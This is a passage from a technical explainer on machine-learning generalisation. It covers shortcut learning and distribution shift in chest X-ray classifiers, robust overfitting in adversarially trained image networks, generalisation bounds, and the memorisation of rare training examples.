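The AUC is (294,000 + 114,800) / 537,600 ≈ 0.76. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5 and the network is useless to a doctor there.

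Training favours this solution because it lowers the loss. Zech and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, which for each image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. A network that has learned only the overall disease rate assigns every image in the pool a 16% probability of disease, and its average loss is 0.440. If it identifies the hospital and outputs 30% or 2% accordingly, its average loss falls by 19%, to 0.354, before it has learned anything about lungs. The weight updates strengthen whatever pattern lowers the loss, whether or not that pattern is related to disease in the lungs.

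The researchers checked this explanation by choosing subsets of patients that differed only in the gap between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. Each subset had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The second column below gives the AUC from ranking patients by hospital alone, calculated as in the example.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC on both hospitals | Network's AUC in Indiana |
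|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the training images from each hospital had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from those hospitals. As the rates diverged, its AUC rose on the pooled test data and fell in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because it rests on the same 39 cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

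### Why the held-out test set does not help

In the example, a held-out test set from the same source would also contain equal numbers of images from hospitals A and B, with disease rates of 30% and 2%. Ranking images by hospital would therefore again give an AUC of about 0.76, and a larger test set would only make this misleading figure more precise.

This failure differs from overfitting, which a held-out test set exposes because the accidents of the training examples do not recur there. The link between hospital and disease is a real property of the training distribution *P*, so it also appears in a held-out set drawn from *P*. It is absent from the deployment distribution *Q* if all the patients there come from one hospital. In the identity from the first section, the error therefore appears in *R*_Q − *R*_P, while the generalisation gap, *R*_P − *R*_train, stays small. Zech and colleagues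 took a standard precaution against overfitting by stopping training when performance on separate images from the same hospitals stopped improving. This could not have prevented the failure, because the shortcut improved performance on those images too.

Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would have revealed the problem in the pooled data, but a shortcut can also exist within one hospital. A network correctly classified all 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai as inpatient or emergency. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient images and 32.8% in the emergency images, so a network could use the department to help predict pneumonia. The researchers later discovered that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

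Some shortcuts would go unnoticed in a test at another hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the network could score well at all of them and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients arriving at an emergency department. The patients in the test data must therefore resemble those doctors will use the network to diagnose.

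### Tests of newer networks at new hospitals

Later networks often rank patients well at a new hospital but flag too many or too few of them. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on unseen images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For the eight findings that the Stanford labels covered, the average AUC of their convolutional network fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. For ten findings, it rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The rise may reflect cleaner test labels more than better performance, because software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports, while five radiologists agreed on each label in Hanoi.

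Each network flags an image as positive when its score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers chose using NIH data. At NIH the convolutional network flagged 42.4% of the images that showed oedema, which is fluid in the lungs. At Stanford it flagged only 0.8% (one image out of 121), although its AUC for oedema there was still 0.83. The AUC can stay high because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score at the new hospital is lower by the same amount, the order doesn't change, but fewer scores reach the old threshold. Detection did not get worse for every finding, and the second network's detection of collapsed lung tissue rose from 49.5% to 70.0%. Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing the thresholds again on a local sample before use. This takes much less work than retraining, but it requires local images with reliable labels.

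A lower disease rate also makes each alarm less likely to be correct, even if the network ranks patients equally well. Zech and colleagues set the threshold at each hospital to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases. The Mount Sinai network's alarms were correct 48% of the time at Mount Sinai but only 1.4% of the time at NIH, mainly because so few NIH patients had pneumonia.

A network's probabilities can also become unreliable. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested two network designs, both trained on Stanford images, on images from a Boston hospital. For fluid around the lungs, one network's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.100 to 0.181. The network that did better on Stanford images also did worse than the other in Boston. The paper attributes this reversal to a shortcut, because heatmaps showed that this network concentrated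 on the upper right lung when detecting collapsed lungs. Heatmaps are weak evidence for a shortcut, since in the tests at Stanford and Hanoi, those for false alarms usually looked as anatomically plausible as those for correct ones.

Other networks performed almost as well at new sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a systematic review, covers six studies published from 2022 to 2025. In one, a network that distinguished COVID-19, influenza and normal lungs on CT scans had an AUC of 0.91 at its original site and 0.90 elsewhere. The AUC of a commercial prostate cancer detector fell from 0.95 to 0.91. Six studies are too few to show how often networks transfer this well, and studies of networks that transfer badly may be less likely to be published.

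A hospital that buys a system can usually test it only as it comes. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested one this way at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria, in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*. The manufacturer had trained the system on more than 300,000 X-rays. The researchers kept its default threshold and checked its answers for 940 patients against CT scans, counting only abnormalities that a radiologist could also see on the X-ray. Detection rates ranged from 64% for collapsed lung tissue to 91% for fractures. For consolidation, the dense patches that pneumonia often causes, the system detected 77% of cases and correctly cleared 82% of the patients without it. Since 172 patients had consolidation and 768 did not, it raised about 132 correct alarms and 138 false ones.

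These figures do not measure distribution shift, because there are no matching figures from the manufacturer's own hospitals. Every patient had also needed a CT scan, so serious disease was probably more common than among ordinary X-ray patients. In a less sick population, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

### Larger and more varied training data

Training on data from more hospitals can create the shortcut it is meant to prevent. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used X-ray collections from four hospitals and nine labels. For each of 108 combinations of hospitals and label, they compared a network trained on one hospital with a network trained on that hospital and a second one. They tested both networks on sick and healthy patients from each of the two hospitals, and scored each network by its accuracy in whichever of these four groups it did worst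 on.

Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 combinations, or 43%, even though the test data came from the same two hospitals. The pattern of errors suggests that many of these networks used the hospital as a shortcut. Such a network should do better on sick patients at the hospital where the disease is common and on healthy patients at the hospital where it is rare, and worse on the other patients. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases. The hospital was again easy to recognise. A network that saw only a central square of 8 × 8 pixels could identify an image's hospital out of the four 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

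Compton and colleagues then removed healthy patients from one hospital's data until the disease rates matched. The balanced pool beat the unbalanced pool in 45 of the 47 bad cases, but it also beat training on one hospital in only 33. Balancing also discards data, and it made the result worse in 26 of the 61 combinations where the second hospital had helped. Accuracy depends on the threshold as well as the ranking, and none of these networks had its threshold adjusted for each hospital. Adjusting it might have avoided some of the losses without new training data.

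More detailed images and a better starting point for training may also help. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2026) used 816,183 X-rays from seven collections in Asia, Europe and North America to compare networks that had first learned from ordinary photographs by three different methods. With images of 512 × 512 pixels, the newest method gave the best results for adult patients, and its advantage persisted in tests at other institutions. That advantage does not measure how much accuracy a network loses when it moves to another hospital. The gains were greatest for small abnormalities. Zech and colleagues had shrunk their images to 224 × 224 pixels and suspected that the lost detail increased the reliance on shortcuts. Larger images seem to preserve useful detail, but that alone does not show that the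 networks relied less on shortcuts.

Adding artificial variation to the training data can also help. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a study in which researchers added synthetic brain scans to the training data of a multiple sclerosis lesion detector, and its AUC on outside data rose from 0.836 to 0.933.

### Removing the shortcut

Developers who know the shortcut can train a network to ignore it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for the direction of the X-ray beam, which passes through the patient from front to back or back to front. Front-to-back images typically come from portable machines, which are used for sicker patients. A second network is trained to predict the direction from the pneumonia detector's output, while the detector is trained to make that prediction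 fail. ("Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to altered images.) This detector did better at an outside hospital than one trained in the ordinary way. The method needs a record of the shortcut for every training image, so it cannot remove a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

*RoentMod* (2025) presents a program that edits a real X-ray to show an additional disease. Adding edited X-rays to the NIH training data broke up the usual combinations of diseases. This largely corrected the network's reliance on one disease as a sign of another, but the network still reported pneumonia too often when the program had added a lung mass. Because each edit added only one disease, the training also made the network more likely to miss a disease when another was present. On X-ray collections from Spain and Boston, networks trained on far more patients still did better.

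Networks may use many other shortcuts. *RoentMod* lists the patient's age, sex and body size, which a network can estimate from an X-ray, as well as pacemakers and tubes. Deleting everything except the relevant organ can make results at new hospitals worse. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), networks trained only on the relevant region often had an AUC close to 0.5 on outside data, about the same as networks trained on images with that region removed. Complete images gave the best results at new hospitals for pneumonia and several other conditions. Cropping evidently removes useful information along with the shortcuts, and the lung area still contains some traces of the hospital.

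### Monitoring after deployment

A network that works well when a hospital first installs it can fail later, when the hospital buys a new scanner or its patients change. To detect such failures, hospitals often rely on user complaints, occasional audits and reports of harm, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026). *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic programme at the Mayo Clinic, which covers 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Automatic alerts report technical failures every day, and weekly checks look for new scanner models and for image settings outside the earlier range. Staff also review each algorithm once a year.

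The weekly counts showed that two of the algorithms had stopped running. In one case somebody had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm. Run counts are useful for catching such failures, but they would not expose a network that relies on a shortcut, because it keeps running and producing normal-looking answers. Most of the Mayo algorithms outline organs or improve images, and a specialist can see at a glance if an outline is wrong, while a missed pneumonia is harder to spot.

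Monitoring software can compare new images with old ones without knowing the correct diagnoses. The difficulty is that a change in the images need not affect the answers. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated this with two public chest X-ray networks. Each network summarises a picture as a list *h* of 1,024 numbers, and its last layer calculates 18 outputs as *Wh* + *b*, where *W* and *b* are fixed weights. If a change δ satisfies *W*δ = 0, then

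*W*(*h* + δ) + *b* = *Wh* + *b*,

and every output stays the same. There are 1,013 independent directions in which this is true. The researchers made six such changes, and a monitor that watched the summaries raised an alarm for all six, although the networks' answers had not changed. A monitor that watched five of the outputs raised none.

They also altered the pictures in 30 ways, such as by blurring them or changing the contrast. The first monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the second in 52%. The most useful signal depended on which measure of performance the hospital wanted to protect, so the monitor with fewer alarms was not necessarily better. Both networks had failed the quality standard that the researchers set in advance, so the results concern the logic of monitoring and provide little evidence of how well it would work in a clinic.

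The network's confidence helps somewhat in judging whether an individual patient's alarm is false. In the tests by Chapagai and colleagues, 56.6% of the convolutional network's alarms in Hanoi were false. The share was 42.1% among the half of alarms with the highest confidence, and 50.3% among the half whose heatmaps concentrated most on the chest. Adding the heatmap measure to a confidence-based error detector set up at NIH made that detector worse in Hanoi, because the relation between plausible heatmaps and correct answers had reversed.

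Measuring directly how often a network is wrong requires correct diagnoses to compare with its answers. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses systems that would clear healthy patients in the United Kingdom without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists check a random selection of the cleared X-rays. If one cleared X-ray in 500 shows a disease the system missed, radiologists must check about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. Formal verification cannot replace these checks unless somebody can describe mathematically how the new hospital's images differ, a condition discussed in a later section.

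## Adversarially trained image classifiers that overfit

Testing on held-out images detects overfitting more easily than it detects a hospital shortcut, but it is hard to predict which networks will overfit. A network with more weights than training examples can memorise every training label. Traditional theory suggested that such a network would do badly on new examples unless developers constrained it during training.

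In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 random labels. A random label has no relation to the picture, so a network can fit it only by memorising it. A network with about 1.65 million weights got 100% of these training labels right but only 9.8% of the test labels, which is no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network got 100% of the training labels and 85.8% of the test labels right. The generalisation gap was 90 points with random labels and 14 with true ones, although the network and the training procedure were the same. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a bigger network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

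Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely, doesn't explain the difference. When trained on true labels, the network did fairly well without it, reaching 85.8% test accuracy. Adding random crops of the pictures and a penalty on large weights raised this to 89.1%. The network could still memorise random labels when the penalty was on.

Ordinary networks also often improve as they grow beyond the size at which they can memorise the whole training set. As a network grows, its test error may fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. According to *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), the error peaks when the network can only just fit the training set, while a larger network can fit it in several ways. Near the peak, a few wrong labels can distort the whole function, because hardly any other function fits them.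 In a larger network, training can settle on a smoother function. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes a similar curve as training gets longer, with 15% of the CIFAR-10 labels deliberately made wrong. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back three decades before its recent rediscovery, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Still, developers of ordinary classifiers commonly train large networks for as long as they can, because the test error seldom gets much worse.

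### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training behaves differently. It trains the network on the worst altered version of each picture that an attack finds. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) studied it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, training made 200 passes through the whole set. On each pass, PGD attacked every picture with ten steps of 2/255, within a radius of 8/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten after 100 passes and again after 150.

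The error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. The table gives each network's lowest error on attacked images, its average error on them over the last five passes through the training data, and its error on unaltered images at the same two points.

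| Pictures | ε | Error under attack, lowest | Error under attack, end | Ordinary error, at lowest point | Ordinary error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from further training of an existing network and fluctuated widely. On the other three datasets, ordinary test error fell slightly while error under attack rose, so a developer who watched only ordinary test error would have missed the overfitting.

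Although overfitting causes this failure, the identity from the first section would also count it as adversarial vulnerability. If the pictures in use are of the same kind as those in training, the identity's adversarial term is the error under attack minus the ordinary error. On CIFAR-10, this term rises from 29.3 to 38.0 points during the later part of training. Detecting the overfitting requires comparing the error under attack on training pictures with the error under attack on test pictures.

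Stopping training early prevents most of the damage. Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with TRADES, a method from the 2019 paper on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy described in the first section. TRADES had a reported error under attack of 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance over plain adversarial training. Plain adversarial training reached 42.3% with the same network design and attack when Rice and colleagues used the best version saved during training. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from new training algorithms.

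The stopping point in that comparison was chosen using the test set, which makes the result slightly too favourable. The bias seems to be small. On a smaller network, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training pictures to decide when to stop. The test error under attack was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the version that did best on the test set. They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on this smaller network, tuning each one.

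| Remedy | Lowest error under attack | Error under attack at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the total size of the weights (ℓ1) | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on the squared weights (ℓ2) | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout: blank out a random patch of each picture | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup: blend pairs of pictures and their labels | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra pictures, labelled by another classifier | 40.2% | 47.1% |

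By the end of training, no remedy used alone had beaten early stopping. The penalties, cutout and mixup were either too weak to prevent overfitting or so strong that the network underfitted. Only extra images combined with early stopping improved on early stopping alone. With the extra images, error on adversarial images was 47.1% at the end of training, but it varied widely from one pass through the data to the next, and stopping at a good point reduced it to 40.2%.

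Changing the learning rate more gradually only smoothed the error curve, and the lowest error during training was worse. As networks got wider, their error under attack followed a double descent curve, and the widest networks had the lowest error both at their best point in training and at the end. But at every width, the error still rose from its lowest point by the end of training. Longer training and larger networks both add capacity to fit the examples, but in adversarial training only a larger network reliably helps.

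A separate problem, catastrophic overfitting, affects faster versions of adversarial training that use a one-step attack. The network learns to withstand this attack but fails against PGD, a stronger one. This failure can be detected on the training pictures, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on new pictures. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a fast method collapsed in about half its runs and that none of four runs with a safeguard collapsed.

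### Why robustness needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already reported a large gap in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their CIFAR-10 network fitted its training set almost perfectly even under attack, but its test accuracy was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% on unaltered images. They suspected that a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy may be too small for robustness, and proved this in a simple model of data.

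The model makes these assumptions:

- There are two equally common labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and each input *x* is a list of *d* numbers.
- The inputs with label *y* form a bell-shaped cloud around the centre *y*θ. The noise in each of the *d* numbers is independent and has standard deviation σ.
- The centre θ has length √*d*, so its entries have a typical size of 1, and σ is at most a small constant times *d*^(1/4).
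- The adversary may change every number by up to ε, where ε is at most 1/4.

One training example (*x*, *y*) is enough for ordinary accuracy, using a linear classifier with weights *w* = *yx* and a threshold of zero. With *d* = 10,000 and σ = 5, the score in favour of the correct label averages 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,500, so it almost never has the wrong sign.

The adversary can lower that score by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, as in the linear attack described earlier. Each weight is a true value of about 1 plus noise of about 5, so the average size is about 4.07. With ε = 0.25, the adversary can lower the score by 0.25 × 10,000 × 4.07 ≈ 10,200, which is enough to reverse more than half of the answers. Most of this reduction comes from the noise in the weights. Averaging *yx* over four training examples halves that noise, so the adversary can lower the score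 by only about 5,400 and the classifier withstands almost every attack.

If *d* grows to 100 million and σ grows to 50, in proportion to *d*^(1/4), one example still gives the same ordinary accuracy, but reducing the noise in each weight to the same level as before takes 400 examples. The number of inputs has grown by a factor of 10,000, and the number of examples needed for robustness has grown by the square root of that factor, 100.

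A cleverer algorithm cannot avoid this cost. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if σ is proportional to *d*^(1/4) and θ is itself random, every learning method has an expected error under attack of nearly one half when the number of examples is below

*c* ε² √*d* / log *d*,

where *c* is a constant. A classifier that always gives the same answer does about as well. Averaging examples succeeds with a number proportional to ε²√*d*, so the two results differ only by the logarithm.

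The number of extra examples that robustness requires depends heavily on the kind of data, and real pictures are not bell-shaped clouds. In a second model, every input value is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for robustness too. A similar rounding step made networks much more resistant on MNIST, where the digits are almost black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on parts of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and found that the networks needed many more pictures to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

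The theorem helps explain why the gap is so wide, but not why the error on new pictures rises during training, since the number of examples stays the same.

### Two explanations for the rise

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute the overfitting to the one-hot labels normally used in training, which assign a probability of 1 to the correct class and 0 to all the others. These labels train the network to be certain even about the worst altered versions of pictures near the boundary between two classes, where it should be unsure. In their account, the network first learns the easy pictures, then memorises inappropriate labels for the hard ones after the cut in the learning rate.

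Robust overfitting disappears when ε is small, as this explanation predicts, because slightly altered pictures stay further from the boundary. Which pictures are hard also seems to be a property of the data. When Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting weights and ranked the training pictures by their loss under attack, the rankings had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order. Their remedy keeps a running average of the network's past answers for each picture and penalises answers that move far from it. Against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 47.7% at its best to 41.8% at the end of training without the remedy, and from 50.6% to 49.6% with it.

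*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) attributes this overfitting to training images that are too easy. Removing images with a large loss under attack, shortly before the overfitting normally begins, did not prevent it, but removing images with a small loss did. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate was cut. Yu and colleagues suggest that as the network becomes more robust, attacks on these images become too weak for it to learn anything useful from them.

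This is direct evidence against a simple version of the one-hot explanation, in which only the hardest pictures cause the overfitting. But the explanations may overlap, because a hard picture has a small loss once the network memorises it, and both remedies keep the network from fitting such pictures completely. Removing every picture with a small loss also slows all fitting, which might prevent the overfitting whatever its cause.

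Yu and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the loss from becoming too small, and their results show that a small drop in robust accuracy can be misleading. Scaling up small losses reduced the drop under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 7.9 points to almost nothing, but the network's best robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 28.1%, compared with 48.0% for plain adversarial training. The other method slightly disturbs the weights during training to raise the small losses. The network trained this way reached 50.7% under AutoAttack and was still at 50.3% at the end of training.

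A smaller generalisation gap can also mean that the network fits its training pictures less well. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) replaced the usual activation function, which each neuron applies to its combined input and which bends sharply at zero, with a smooth one. On CIFAR-10, the gap in robust accuracy shrank from 33.2 to 7.2 points because robust accuracy on the training pictures fell from 82.5% to 56.2%. On test pictures, it was 49.3% with the usual function and 48.9% with the smooth one. The change helped more on CIFAR-100, where final robust accuracy rose from 18.8% to 24.3%, but early stopping with the usual function reached 25.9%.

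### More data and larger networks

Since then, the largest gains have come from scale. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with network size, the number of training images and the quality of synthetic images made by another model. Its best network reached 73.71% under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, about three points above the previous record. The early networks of 2017 and 2018 had reached 46% to 47% under weaker attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists a network from the 2024 paper first on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, so the result appears to remain the best published.

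*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, describes theoretical results in which a classifier needs more weights as well as more examples if its output is to change only slowly with its input.

Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares at this radius, the robust ones classify 82% to 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, while an ordinary reference network gets 99.4%. The gap remains substantial when the robust and ordinary networks have the same design.

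The 2024 study also found that further scaling will not bring robust accuracy to 100%. When its researchers showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best network, people misclassified many of them too. An attack limited only by the change in each pixel value can apparently alter a small picture so much that it no longer clearly belongs to its original class. The first section's assumption that ε is too small to change the correct label therefore fails for some CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255. The researchers argue for a different limit on attacks that would exclude such pictures. Under the current limit, part of the remaining 26% error comes from the test's use of labels that no longer clearly apply.

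### What a generalisation bound promises

Statistical learning theory offers guarantees about overfitting in the form of generalisation bounds. A standard one for two labels states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of *n* training examples, every network in a given class satisfies

*R*_P ≤ *R*_train + *C* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

The term *C*, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the best network in the class can match random labels on average. It is 0 if the networks can do no better than chance and 1 if they can match any labels perfectly. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that their experiment measures almost exactly this. Since large networks do match random labels, *C* is close to 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error is at most about 100%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that a simple class of possible networks cannot explain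 good generalisation, because the class is not simple.

Other bounds depend on the particular network that training produces. Suppose one can describe it in *k* bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data. The term *C* then disappears, and the last term becomes

√((*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

Writing out 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each takes about 53 million bits. With 50,000 examples, the term is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. To reduce the term to 10 points with 95% confidence, the description would have to fit in about 1,400 bits. But the formula does distinguish between the two networks in the random-label experiment. Describing a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes takes at least about 166,000 bits, because the labels could be recovered from the description. Its bound therefore exceeds 100%. A network that has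 learned a real pattern may need far fewer bits. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports that larger networks can be more compressible while fitting the training data equally well, and that related bounds can follow the second fall in double descent.

The theory is less helpful for error under attack. Dong and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks on four measures of complexity, some of them taken from proposed bounds. Three of the measures predicted the gap between training and test error poorly, and some networks trained on random labels even appeared less complex than networks trained on true ones. The fourth measure, how much the loss changes when the weights move slightly, predicted the gap more reliably.

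Even a tight bound would guarantee something different from formal verification. It would limit the average error on new examples drawn from *P*, like the training examples, with a small chance of failing because the training set was unrepresentative. That average can be low even if the network always fails on a rare type of input. A formal proof about a trained network covers every input in a stated set, wherever the inputs come from, but none outside it. An overfitted network could be proven robust around nearly all its training pictures and still be easy to fool on new ones.

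The two kinds of guarantee can be combined by running the verifier on pictures not used in training. If it proves that a network withstands every allowed change on 6,000 of 10,000 fresh pictures from *P*, the network's error under attack on *P* is at most 41.2%, with 95% confidence. The pictures without a proof account for 40 points of this bound, and the other 1.2 points allow for sampling error.

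## Language models and facts they have seen once

An input can belong to the training distribution *P* and still be so rare that the training set hardly covers it. If a type of input has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is about a 37% chance that 10,000 training examples include none of it, as with the test set in the first section. There is also about a 37% chance that they include exactly one, and about a 26% chance that they include two or more. A network can therefore fail on such inputs without an adversary or a distribution shift. Collecting ten times as much data would cover this type, but types ten times rarer would then be just as likely to be missed or seen only once.

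The share of training examples that are the only one of their type is roughly the chance that the next example will be of a type the training set lacks. If 17% of the training examples are the only one of their type, about 17% of new examples will be of an unseen type. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It works because, in a training set of *n* examples, a type with probability *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) to the expected share of examples that are the only one of their type, and *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* to the chance that the next example is of an unseen type. These two amounts are almost equal for rare types.

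### When memorising rare examples helps

Many datasets have a long tail, meaning that rare types together make up a large share of the data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a network trained on such data must memorise rare examples to get close to the lowest possible error. He treats each class as a mixture of types. Pictures of birds, for example, differ in species, viewpoint and background. He assumes that, for many of these types, a network cannot label examples reliably until it has seen at least one.

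A type that appears once in *n* examples may have a probability of about 1/*n*, in which case it will probably matter again. It may also be an outlier so rare that it will hardly ever recur. Nothing in a single example shows which it is, so a network can only be sure of learning the useful ones by memorising the outliers too. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest attainable error + τ × (expected number of single examples the network gets wrong).

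Here τ is the average probability of a type that has appeared exactly once. If α is the probability of a type before anyone has seen the data, then

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(*n* − 1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(*n* − 1)].

In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, and the *i*-th most common type has a probability proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their type, and τ is about 0.47/*n*. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, because the network must guess the class of the 17% of new examples whose type it has not seen, and one guess in ten is right. If the network also guesses on types it has seen once, its error is about 7 percentage points higher.

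| | Training error | Error on fresh examples | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises single examples | 0% | 15% | 15 points |
| Guesses on single examples | 15% | 22% | 7 points |

Memorisation doubles the generalisation gap here and still lowers the error. Feldman defines how much a network memorises an example as the probability that it gets the label right when the example is in the training set, minus the probability that it does so when the example is left out. The average of this difference over the training set equals the generalisation gap in expectation. A large gap therefore shows that the network memorised many labels, but not that memorising them did harm. The network in the first row does not overfit in the strict sense, because its error is the lowest attainable.

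The argument extends to some wrong labels. If a type has only one example, memorising its label is still the best choice when that label is more likely to be right than any other, even though it will sometimes be wrong. If the type has many other examples, the network can infer the right label from those, and memorising a wrong one may do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far such theories apply to typical datasets.

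### A test on pictures

Testing the theory directly would mean removing each training example in turn and retraining the network many times without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020) used a method that needed less computation in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training pictures. For any picture, they could then compare the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

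About 32% of the ImageNet training pictures had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of pictures at random. So the memorised pictures were more useful than average, although some were ambiguous or mislabelled.

The theory also predicts that a model's answer on a particular test picture should sometimes depend on a single training picture. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which training on a memorised picture raised the chance of correctly classifying a test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 888 test pictures, or 8.9% of the test set, and 774 of them depended this strongly on only one training picture. Training without the influential pictures reduced accuracy from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888 test pictures and from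 76.1% to 73.5% overall, so those 888 accounted for nearly all of the overall loss.

Some of the pairs are artefacts. When the effect exceeded 40 points, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the pairs had smaller effects, and most of these showed similar but separate scenes, as the theory requires. On MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, there were only 35 pairs.

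If a network's accuracy on rare types depends on memorisation, methods that limit memorisation should harm groups with few training examples most. Feldman and Zhang expect model compression to have this effect, and cite earlier work that found it in training methods designed to protect privacy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of them.

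### From generating statements to classifying them

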